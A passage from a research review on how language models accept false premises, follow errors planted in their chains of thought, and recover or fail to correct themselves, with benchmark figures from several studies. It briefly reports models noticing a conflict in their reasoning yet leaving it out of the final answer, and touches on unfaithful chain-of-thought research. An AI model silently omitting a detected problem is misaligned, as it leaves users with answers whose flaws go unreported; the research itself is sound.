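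The format may have understated the models' ability to detect false premises. No option lets a model identify the premise as false, and "I do not know" is an odd answer for a model that has detected the error. Shafiei and colleagues also let four of the models write a short explanation with their answer, but the scores were no better overall (46% for Claude and 20% for GPT-4o). The format could also inflate the score of a model that tends to choose "I do not know", because MultiHoax has no questions with true premises to test whether the model chooses it for those too.

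Splitting up a question like this one could help expose its false premise. If one node finds that Nemati first carried the flag in Rio, the next node receives a simpler question: which Iranian won the 125 kg gold in Rio in 2016? That node can find the false premise in one step instead of two. But splitting a task can also hide an error by removing context, as in the yogurt tree. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a worker needs the missing context or its own general knowledge to find the error.

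### An audit with answerable controls

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers. The model has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and no larger model or person checks its output.

The test had 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist, and 150 ordinary questions as controls. The model gave a confident answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions and declined or challenged the premise in the other 30.9%. It needlessly refused only one of the 150 controls (0.7%). It could therefore object more often before needless objections became a serious problem.

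The model's stated confidence didn't help identify the invented answers. On factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100, whether or not the model was right. Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell confident correct answers from confident wrong ones, counting an answer as confident if its stated confidence was at least 80. The classifier used 15 features visible to a reader, such as length, hedging and readability. Given one answer of each kind, it would have ranked them correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A downstream worker that receives such an answer can't judge it by its style either.

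Three other models of similar size confidently answered far fewer of the false-premise questions than Apple's model did: 26.4% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.3% for Ministral-3B. Part of the difference may come from the setup, since Apple's model had to fit its answers into a fixed structure, while the others ran on an outside service. Pandey and colleagues also recognised refusals and objections by matching set phrases, which could miss those with unusual wording.

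Pandey and colleagues had Apple's model answer each question several times and withheld the answer if the attempts disagreed. This reduced confident invented answers from 75% to 3%. The method takes several times the computation, and it works only when the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

### Repeating a false premise in a conversation

A wrong subanswer may come up in many later questions. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated false premises with 20 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each of the 1,080 conversations had ten questions about one picture. The first three questions described an object correctly, and the other seven all used the same wrong description, such as calling a train a bus.

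Correction rates varied widely between models. Across the seven misleading questions, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max corrected the description 68.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 58.8%, GPT-5.4 29.4% and GPT-5 7.9%. On the correct questions, the models objected about 1% of the time on average, so the high scores did not come from objecting to everything.

Many models also became less likely to correct the error as it was repeated. GPT-5.4 corrected about 37% of the wrong descriptions the first time and 27% the seventh time. The correction rate fell by more than five percentage points for ten of the 20 models. A single test question can therefore overstate how well a model resists a repeated error.

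The models also corrected some types of error more often than others. On average, they corrected a wrong identity (a train called a bus) in about 56% of cases, a wrong attribute such as colour in 41%, and a wrong location in 15%. An answer can still be useful without a correction. When the user asked about the "bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it seemed to be at a station platform, which didn't depend on the vehicle being a bus. Ma and colleagues call this cooperation and do not count it as an error, though they can't tell whether a model noticed the mistake and went along with it or failed to notice it.

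### Scores of more recent models

Most of the models in these tests are now old. For newer ones, much of the evidence comes from BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev publishes under the name petergpt. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions. According to Steel.dev, a site that lists benchmarks, three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial challenge (the model raises a problem but still engages with the question) or accepted nonsense.

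According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time, while other companies' models have improved less. In a May 2026 entry in petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially challenged 39, and accepted the nonsense in 27.

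How well GPT-5.5 did depends on how one counts partial challenges. It raised some objection to 73 questions but clearly rejected only 34. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis, argues that the benchmark confuses detecting nonsense with firmly refusing to engage with it. On that view, part of Claude's lead comes from its style. One of the three graders is also a Claude model, which could favour answers written in Claude's style.

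Anthropic has its own test of how models handle questions with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that this model, one of the strongest of early 2026, handled 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using a test it had recently made harder, and companies have released stronger models since.

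### Why models accept false premises

A model may accept a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false. The on-device audit supports this explanation. Across repeated attempts, the invented answers from Apple's model varied enough that checking for disagreement exposed nearly all of them. This suggests the model was guessing, since a stored false belief should have produced the same wrong answer each time.

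Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, however. In PCBench the input itself contains the contradiction, and models still missed most of the errors when nobody asked them to check. Nor did familiar subjects help in MultiHoax. The six models did worst on questions about the United States, choosing "I do not know" 17% of the time against 23% to 25% for the other six countries, although they had probably read more about the United States than about Iran. (Shafiei and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which drafted the questions, knew enough about the United States to write harder ones.)

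In many cases the model seems to have the knowledge it needs but not use it. The best evidence is the gap between critique on request and unprompted critique, which for o4-mini were 74.2% and 4.0%. PCBench counts a critique as valid only if it identifies the actual flaw, so vague objections prompted by an instruction to check don't raise the score. The models must therefore have been able to find most of the flaws that they reported only on request. The gap was also wider for the largest Qwen3 model than for the smallest. Without extended reasoning, critique on request rose from 59.9% to 70.0% between the two, while unprompted critique rose only from 20.6% to 24.7%.

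Models sometimes fail to use this knowledge because they don't check the premise, but they also sometimes detect a problem and leave it out of their answer. On the yarn problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that a quarter of a skein does not equal 182 yards, then ignored the fraction and answered 364 yards without mentioning the conflict. Li and colleagues suspect that o3-mini and o4-mini often do the same, which would explain why they score so low by default and so high when asked to check the question.

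For factual questions, an experimenter could ask about the premise directly to find out whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it. If the model correctly says that no Iranian won the 125 kg class in Rio, but names an Iranian winner when the original question assumes there was one, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. MultiHoax doesn't include this step, so low scores on it could come from either cause.

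The remaining explanation is that training rewards cooperation. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from problems with correct premises, and that later training favours complete answers over complaints about the question. They did not test this, but several comparisons between models fit it. Apple's model and its three rivals are similar in size, yet their rates of confident invented answers ranged from 7.3% to 69.1%. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18.4% of harmless texts, while the others refused none, so a general reluctance to refuse can't explain its results. In the conversations about pictures, GPT-4.1 corrected 58.7% of the wrong descriptions and the newer GPT-5 only 7.9%. GPT-5 is the more capable model, so it is unlikely to have become that much worse at recognising objects such as a train.

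Arena, a company that runs model leaderboards, draws a similar conclusion from BullshitBench. It argues that developers can train models to detect nonsense, because Claude models were far ahead of others and extended reasoning made most other model families worse. This evidence is indirect, since the companies' models differ in many ways besides their training on false premises.

A more direct test is to compare the same model before and after training. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on questions about images, some with false premises, and rewarded it for correct judgements and sound reasoning. Its main recognition score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. So training does change the behaviour, but the gain was small, the test questions were much like the training questions, and the original model was already fairly good at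 them.

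## Mistakes planted in a model's chain of thought

A user can introduce a false premise, for example by asking about Einstein's chemistry prize. A model can also introduce one itself by writing a wrong step in a long calculation and building on it. The question is still correct, so the model can often check the step against it. To find out whether models make this check, researchers plant a wrong step in a model's reasoning and see what the model writes next.

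### How the experiment works

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Give the model a question and keep its chain of thought if the final answer is correct.
2. Split the chain into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs.
3. Alter one step so that it is wrong.
4. Delete everything after that step.
5. Let the model continue from there, as if it had written the altered step itself.
6. Compare the new final answer with the original one.

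Researchers must delete the steps after the planted mistake because those steps still contain the correct values. They must also have the model continue the same text because, as Jia and Mu point out, a model that receives the faulty chain with a new request for the answer can simply solve the question again.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an early version of this procedure on a large model from Anthropic. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to work out what percentage of the whole population has at least four. It correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning but not in the question. The model took 20% of 30%, got 6%, found that this was not one of the answer options,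 and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. A model might settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it, in which case a mistake planted in the justification would leave the answer unchanged. Lanham and colleagues, like Radhakrishnan and colleagues, therefore saw a changed answer as an encouraging sign, even though in a task divided into subquestions it means that the model accepted a wrong subanswer.

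The experiment used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and compared the model's answer after a planted mistake with its original answer, whether or not the original was right. Averaged over the positions of the mistake, roughly 52% of answers changed on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 7% on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Writing out its reasoning also helped the model more on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%, than on ARC Easy, where it scored 96% either way. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, doesn't fit this pattern. Written reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point, but about 31% of the answers changed.

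Yee and colleagues planted wrong numbers in the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B, and read the continuations by hand to separate explicit corrections from silent bypasses. They also wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A silent bypass suggests that it doesn't, because the correct answer must have come from somewhere other than the faulty text. An explicit correction is consistent with the model using what it wrote.

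Three things affected how often the models recovered:

- **Size of the error:** All three models recovered more often when the planted number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. GPT-4 made more explicit corrections, while the other two mainly made more silent bypasses.
- **Signs of sloppiness:** Replacing ten characters in the earlier text with random ones, without touching any numbers, made all three recover more often. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes led to more explicit corrections but raised the total number of recoveries only slightly, and not measurably for Llama-3.
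- **Evidence for the correct value:** GPT-4, the only model in this test, recovered most often from a miscopied number, which it could look up earlier in the text. It recovered less often from a wrong calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice.

The effect of repetition is a problem for divided tasks. If a later subanswer relies on node A's figure of 18 packs and repeats it, the root node receives the figure twice and may treat the second appearance as confirmation.

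### Error following on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu ran the procedure on a much larger scale. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT grade-school math problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU, and difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Of 11,390 questions, Gemma answered 7,691 correctly in at least three steps. Jia and Mu altered a step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through each chain, which gave them 21,238 continuations to classify.

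They used seven kinds of planted error. Two changed the arithmetic in GSM8K problems, and five changed the argument in the other two sets. The table shows how often Gemma followed each kind to a wrong answer:

| Planted error | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Swap an operation, such as plus for minus | 2.6% | – | – |
| Assert a wrong answer with confidence | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
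| Rule out the correct answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reverse a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| Add a misleading analogy | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Deny a factual claim | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| **All** | **3.9%** | **22.3%** | **40.9%** |

Gemma followed planted errors more often on benchmarks where its ordinary accuracy was lower. That accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma also followed early errors more often than late ones, with rates of 33.5% for errors planted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% for those planted three quarters of the way through. This is partly because the model has more steps left in which to use an early error.

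The other continuations reached the correct answer. On MMLU, Jia and Mu classified 41.5% of all continuations as silent bypasses and 36.3% as explicit corrections. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 37.4% and 21.7%.

### Which of these figures depend on the judge

Jia and Mu counted a continuation as following the error if its final answer was wrong. They sorted only the continuations with correct answers into bypass and correction, and a language model judge did much of this sorting. Rewording the judge's instructions therefore moved many cases between these two categories without changing the number of followed errors.

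Corrections are hard to distinguish from bypasses when a model uses the correct value without comment. In one logic problem, the planted step claimed that "not(True)" evaluates to True. Gemma then treated the expression as False and got the right answer. Under the judge's main instructions, this counted as a correction because the model had corrected the error through its calculation. Under Jia and Mu's own definition, it is a bypass because nothing in the text shows that Gemma noticed the claim.

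The human annotators took the second view, reclassifying 86 of 119 "corrections" as bypasses in a sample weighted towards disputed cases. The figures of 36.3% and 21.7% are therefore probably much too high.

The error-following rate has a different weakness, because it depends on a program that extracts the final answer from the text. The annotators checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the program had marked wrong and found that 14 were right, mostly because the program had taken a stray letter "A" as the answer. They found no such mistakes on GSM8K or MMLU. If the program misjudged the same share of all the BIG-Bench Hard continuations it marked wrong, the true rate there would be about 25% instead of 40.9%, slightly above MMLU's 22.3%. In a small random sample, the annotators found that 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard and 4 of 27 on MMLU followed the error.

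Gemma clearly followed more errors on MMLU than on GSM8K. Whether it followed many more on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU is uncertain.

### Does difficulty matter more than the type of error?

The table above mixes two explanations, since GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical errors. To separate them, Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. They planted false verbal claims in GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic, one of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma followed the errors at these rates:

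| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical change | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Change to the text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The researchers conclude from a regression on 28,584 continuations that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. The comparison of numerical changes supports a strong effect of difficulty, even when the errors are the same size. Adding 1 to a number misled Gemma in 6.1% of continuations on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic.

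The other figures don't support such a lopsided split. On multistep arithmetic, changes to numbers misled Gemma more than three times as often as changes to the text. Text changes misled it no more often there than on MMLU, although Jia and Mu rank multistep arithmetic as the hardest level. Text changes had similar success rates on the other two computational tasks, 22.6% for evaluating true-or-false expressions and 24.2% for counting objects. Number changes misled Gemma slightly less often on those two tasks.

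The regression obscures this in two ways. Its top level of difficulty contains only numerical changes, so it counts the jump to 64.5% as an effect of difficulty. Jia and Mu show, however, that difficulty's share is still about 97% when this level is merged with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard. The regression also treats all five text changes as a single type, even though their rates on MMLU ranged from 8.5% to 31.0%, a wider gap than between the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard averages.

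A better reading is that an error spreads when the model can't easily redo the step and later steps depend on the planted content. Gemma could redo the step on GSM8K. On multistep arithmetic, it could ignore a false remark, but it needed the number to continue. In the yogurt tree, 60 ÷ 4 is so easy that the root node may well write 15 even if node A returns something else. The root node would be more likely to use node A's number if it came from a page of calculations.

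The best evidence that models follow planted errors more often on harder questions comes from within MMLU, where Jia and Mu used the same question format and kinds of error across 29 subjects. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it normally answers 93% of questions correctly. It followed 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally answers 36% correctly.

But some of Gemma's correct answers in the harder subjects must have been lucky, since guessing among four options gives 25%. If Gemma answers some questions reliably and guesses at random on the rest, about 59% of its correct answers in college mathematics were guesses, compared with 2.5% in psychology. Almost any change to the reasoning could change a guess, whether or not the model accepted the planted claim. Jia and Mu did find that new words from the planted step reappeared more often in continuations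 with wrong answers than in bypasses, but on MMLU the rates were only 3.8% and 1.9%.

A model can change its answer even when no mistake has been planted. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, removed the last quarter of chains from five reasoning models and had the same model finish them again. Chains that had originally led to a correct answer reached it again in 45% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The models solved these mathematics and science problems only some of the time, so their answers were already unstable. Jia and Mu removed random variation by having Gemma always choose the most likely next word. Their main experiment still lacks a comparison with a harmless alteration, which would show how many answers change for reasons other than the error.

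The experiment by Iwase and colleagues also provides some evidence about errors that models make on their own. Chains that had originally ended in a wrong answer reached the same wrong answer again in 14% to 62% of cases. The other cases may not all be recoveries, because the new answer could also be wrong, or the original error could have been in the part the researchers deleted. Still, the result suggests that a model doesn't always continue with its own mistake, even late in a chain.

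### Results for two other models

Jia and Mu repeated their main experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length. The share of errors that each model followed was:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

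Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed more errors on each, as one would expect if this depends on how hard the problems are for the particular model. When a sentence planted in a GSM8K solution falsely stated the answer, Llama usually treated the task as finished, and 97.7% of its continuations were empty.

The DeepSeek model followed few of the planted errors even though its ordinary accuracy was low. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training, which they think encourages it to check its work. Another possible explanation is that they planted the errors in the written solution, which this model produces only after reasoning at length. If that reasoning was still in its context, the model could go back to the correct answer it had already worked out.

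They also looked for the three outcomes in Gemma's internal activity. A simple classifier could use this activity to predict, with 86.2% accuracy, whether Gemma would follow an error. But changing the activity rarely altered the outcome. Even the strongest intervention reversed only 14 of 57 cases in which Gemma followed an error.

### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models spend much longer on a problem before answering, and their training teaches them to question their own steps. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

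- **Harmless changes:** a correct step written by another model, or a paraphrase of the reasoning so far.
- **Noise:** random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Misleading changes:** a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

The model then finished each chain eight times, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct. By this measure, most models recovered almost perfectly from most changes in mathematics, science and logic. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps.

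One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) Von Recum and colleagues inserted into the model's chain of thought the invented fact that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the relation in the question.

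The scores may make recovery look easier than it is. A model counts as robust if it gets at least five of eight continuations right, so a model that gets 80% of its continuations right would count as robust about 94% of the time. Some of the planted errors may also have been harmless. A language model wrote them, and the example that von Recum and colleagues print for this problem is true. It states that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, which is exactly the equation needed to solve the problem.

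### Doubt phrases and their cost

After a change, the models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label the next 20 sentences and found that expressions of doubt became much more common after most changes, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. In unchanged reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The models also wrote "wait" after a correct step from another model, then checked the step and carried on, so they seem to write it in response to anything unexpected, not just errors.

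Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed most of the hedging from the earlier text, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Although paraphrasing was meant to preserve the meaning, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the first tenth of a chain, four of five models produced reasoning that was about 60% shorter.

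They conclude that doubt is a central part of recovery. The paraphrase is weak evidence for this, since it changed much more than the expressions of doubt. They tested the idea more directly on the logic problems by adding "Wait" after each change. Averaged over the models, the share of robust results rose by less than one percentage point after a wrong step and by about one point at most after an invented fact. The models already recovered from most of these errors, so there was little room for improvement. The share rose by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening inserted at the 10% mark.

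Recovery also takes extra text, which adds time and expense. For all but one of the models listed, a wrong step made the chain 9% to 32% longer, compared with at most 14% for a correct step from another model. A Wikipedia paragraph added 53% to 665%. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose chains grew about fivefold even after a correct step, so its extra length is a poor measure of how much text it needs to fix errors.

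### When the reasoning starts on the wrong problem

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much less favourable result. (They are a different group from the one that built GSM-DC.) Instead of interrupting a chain, they wrote its beginning. The model received a question along with an opening for its reasoning, and had to continue from there. The openings came in four kinds:

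- **Uninformative:** rambling that contains nothing about the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about a completely different question, such as photosynthesis when the question is about polynomials.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly different question, such as the value of a polynomial at 6 instead of at 8.
- **Incorrect:** an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

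The DeepSeek R1-Distill models tested, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, all averaged above 70% on mathematics, science and programming questions without an inserted opening. Every kind of inserted opening lowered their scores, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92% of its original value.

When Yang and colleagues showed the models the same texts and asked whether the reasoning addressed the given question, the larger models identified irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. As with the false premises in PCBench, they could find the fault when asked but didn't act on it while solving the problem. But the models had great difficulty recognising incorrect openings even when asked.

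Larger models did worse in one case, when Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of thought. The smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed the same tendency. Larger models were more likely to continue with the irrelevant topic.

Phrases expressing doubt didn't prevent these failures. Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it checked its work only on the wrong question. In 28, it continued in the style of the irrelevant opening. Among 30 successful cases, the model detected in 16 that it was working on the wrong question, and in 9 it returned to the right one only when writing its final response. The other 5 were lucky guesses.

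Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the opening raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and complete misdirecting openings, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Even with the larger gains, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes had almost no effect.

### What could explain the different results

The choice of models can't explain much of the difference, because both groups tested several of the same ones, including three R1-Distill models and LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B. The difference must come mainly from the questions, the inserted text or the scoring.

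Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, including the weakest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues took their incorrect openings from that same model, using only questions it had got wrong at least once in five attempts. Since models follow more errors on questions that are hard for them, this difference in question selection probably explains part of the gap for incorrect reasoning.

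Question difficulty can't explain the drop in accuracy after irrelevant openings, which Yang and colleagues used with all their questions. When a model that normally solves more than 70% of the questions loses most of that accuracy, it must be failing on many that are easy for it.

The amount of correct reasoning left in the text is a more likely explanation there. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, a model always had at least the first part of its own correct chain, usually including a restatement of the problem, so it could continue from that reasoning after one strange step. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, all the reasoning so far was about something else, and the model had to go back to the question and start again.

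Von Recum and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of their seven changes, an unrelated opening was the closest to what Yang and colleagues did, and it badly disrupted EXAONE-Deep-32B. Adding "Wait" after it also helped three times as much at the 10% mark as at the 90% mark. At 10%, the model had little of its own reasoning to return to.

Who wrote the earlier reasoning seems to matter less. Von Recum and colleagues also let one model continue another's chain after a change at the 30% mark:

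| Who continued the chain | Chain by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Chain by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chain by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The model that continued the chain made a difference of more than 30 percentage points, and the model that wrote it made a difference of about three at most. The irrelevant openings in the other study also came from R1-Distill models, so their style was familiar. Their subject was the problem. (These tests place the text inside the model's own reasoning, and a model may treat a message that arrives from another model differently.)

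None of this explains why larger models did worse with short irrelevant openings in Yang and colleagues' tests but generally recovered better in von Recum and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to text that differs sharply from what they would normally write, but they didn't test this. Researchers could add the irrelevant openings to von Recum and colleagues' 600 mathematics problems, with and without a few correct steps first, to see how much the easy questions and the remaining correct reasoning each contribute. Outside researchers can run such tests on open models, but companies that hide their models' reasoning don't let users write into it, so Yang and colleagues couldn't include OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

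## Why models miss errors in their own earlier text

When a model follows a mistake planted in its chain of thought, it may be unable to find the mistake, or it may be able to but not check for it. One way to tell which is to present the same mistake as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

### The self-correction blind spot

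A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels marking which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. Tsui tested each planted error twice, once under the user's label and once under the model's. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but added nothing and ended its turn when the error was in its own reply.

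The self-correction blind spot measures how much of a model's ability to recover disappears when the error is in its own output:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. For example, Tsui tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for comparison. It answered 90.6% of some very easy questions correctly when the error was the user's and 46.2% when the error was its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.462 ÷ 0.906, or 49%. The blind spot is negative when a model does better with its own errors. On altered GSM8K problems, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 88.9% with the user's errors and 91.6% with its own, which gives a blind spot of about −3%.

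The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. For every 100 questions a model got right when the error was in the user's message, it got roughly 35 right when the error was in its own output. Tsui found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, but couldn't test most closed models because outsiders can't write the beginning of their replies.

These figures count final answers, so a silent bypass scores as well as an explicit correction. The two conditions also differ in more than the label. A user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has apparently just written "The answer is 3" can simply stop. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a habit of stopping after an answer, like the empty continuations that Jia and Mu got from Llama. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the label from the position in the conversation. (A wrong value that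 a model only has to use, rather than respond to, is a different case again.)

The 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how often models miss the errors they make themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could have caught at least that share in their own output, but may not have known enough to catch the rest.

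*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why planted errors may be easier to correct than a model's own. Two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper proposes that a strong model avoids shallow mistakes, so the ones it still makes are hard to fix.

### What the word "Wait" changes

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows average accuracy with the error in the model's own output:

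| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word "Wait" contains no arithmetic and doesn't show where the error is, so it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Qwen3-32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems when it failed to correct the errors. This is why Tsui describes the ability as present but not activated.

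The word "Wait" hints that something is wrong and keeps the model from stopping. A general readiness to object can't explain the whole gain, because the model also has to reach the right answer. Anyone using "Wait" in practice would still need to know how often it makes a model abandon a correct answer. The word is also less useful for reasoning models, which already had small blind spots in Tsui's tests and, as von Recum and colleagues found, often write such phrases unprompted.

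### Repeating the error under another label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, left the error in the model's reasoning and repeated it word for word in a user message, in the output of a calculator tool or in a block labelled as memory. Every version ended with the same instruction to audit the reasoning so far. A language model then judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

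Llama-3.3-70B corrected none of 30 arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, 60% when a user message repeated them, and 86.7% when the memory block repeated them. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53.3% to 93.3% when either the user message or the memory block repeated the errors. At least one label produced a statistically significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the error without the instruction.

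Repeating a claim could help simply by drawing attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a second copy inside its own reasoning, which raised the correction rate by only 6.7 percentage points. They also compared several ways of setting the copy apart:

| Presentation of the error to Qwen2.5-72B | Explicit corrections |
|---|---|
| Only in its own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in plain brackets | 33.3% |
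| Repeated inside a meaningless tag | 40.0% |
| Repeated in a memory block | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart thus accounts for about 23 of the 53 points gained, and the memory label accounts for the other 30. General warnings produced no comparable gain. When the prompt said that previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen corrected 3.3%.

The labels had little effect on final answers, because the model often bypassed the error without mentioning it, even when the error appeared only in its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues think training teaches models to respond to messages but gives them little practice in finding and rejecting a phrase in their own reasoning.

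In a separate test on problems that Qwen normally solved, it adopted 83.3% of the wrong claims planted in its own reasoning. It adopted at most 3.3% of those that came from outside, which was no higher than the rate at which it produced such claims when none were planted. This result seems at odds with the silent bypasses in the main test, although the two tests used different tasks. A single instruction to treat the memory block as true raised adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

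### Self-conditioning

Past errors can also reduce a model's accuracy when the next step doesn't depend on them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote the new total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

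Sinha and colleagues scored only the latest update. Suppose the true total is 40, the history says 50, and the next word is worth 7. An answer of 57 counts as correct because the model looked up the right value and added it correctly. It is also a case of error following, since it carries the wrong total forward. An answer of 61 would be a new mistake. They found that new mistakes became more common as the share of errors in the history rose, even though most of those errors had no role in the current lookup or addition.

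Serval got Qwen3-8B to follow an earlier error without self-conditioning, meaning that the error didn't lead the model to make new ones. He added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and added 1 correctly each time. When he repeated the true count before each later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

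Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count a model as wrong if it went back to the true total of 47. Such recoveries are unlikely to explain the decline. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested couldn't reliably handle more than about six words at once, so they could hardly have recalculated the total from a hundred words.

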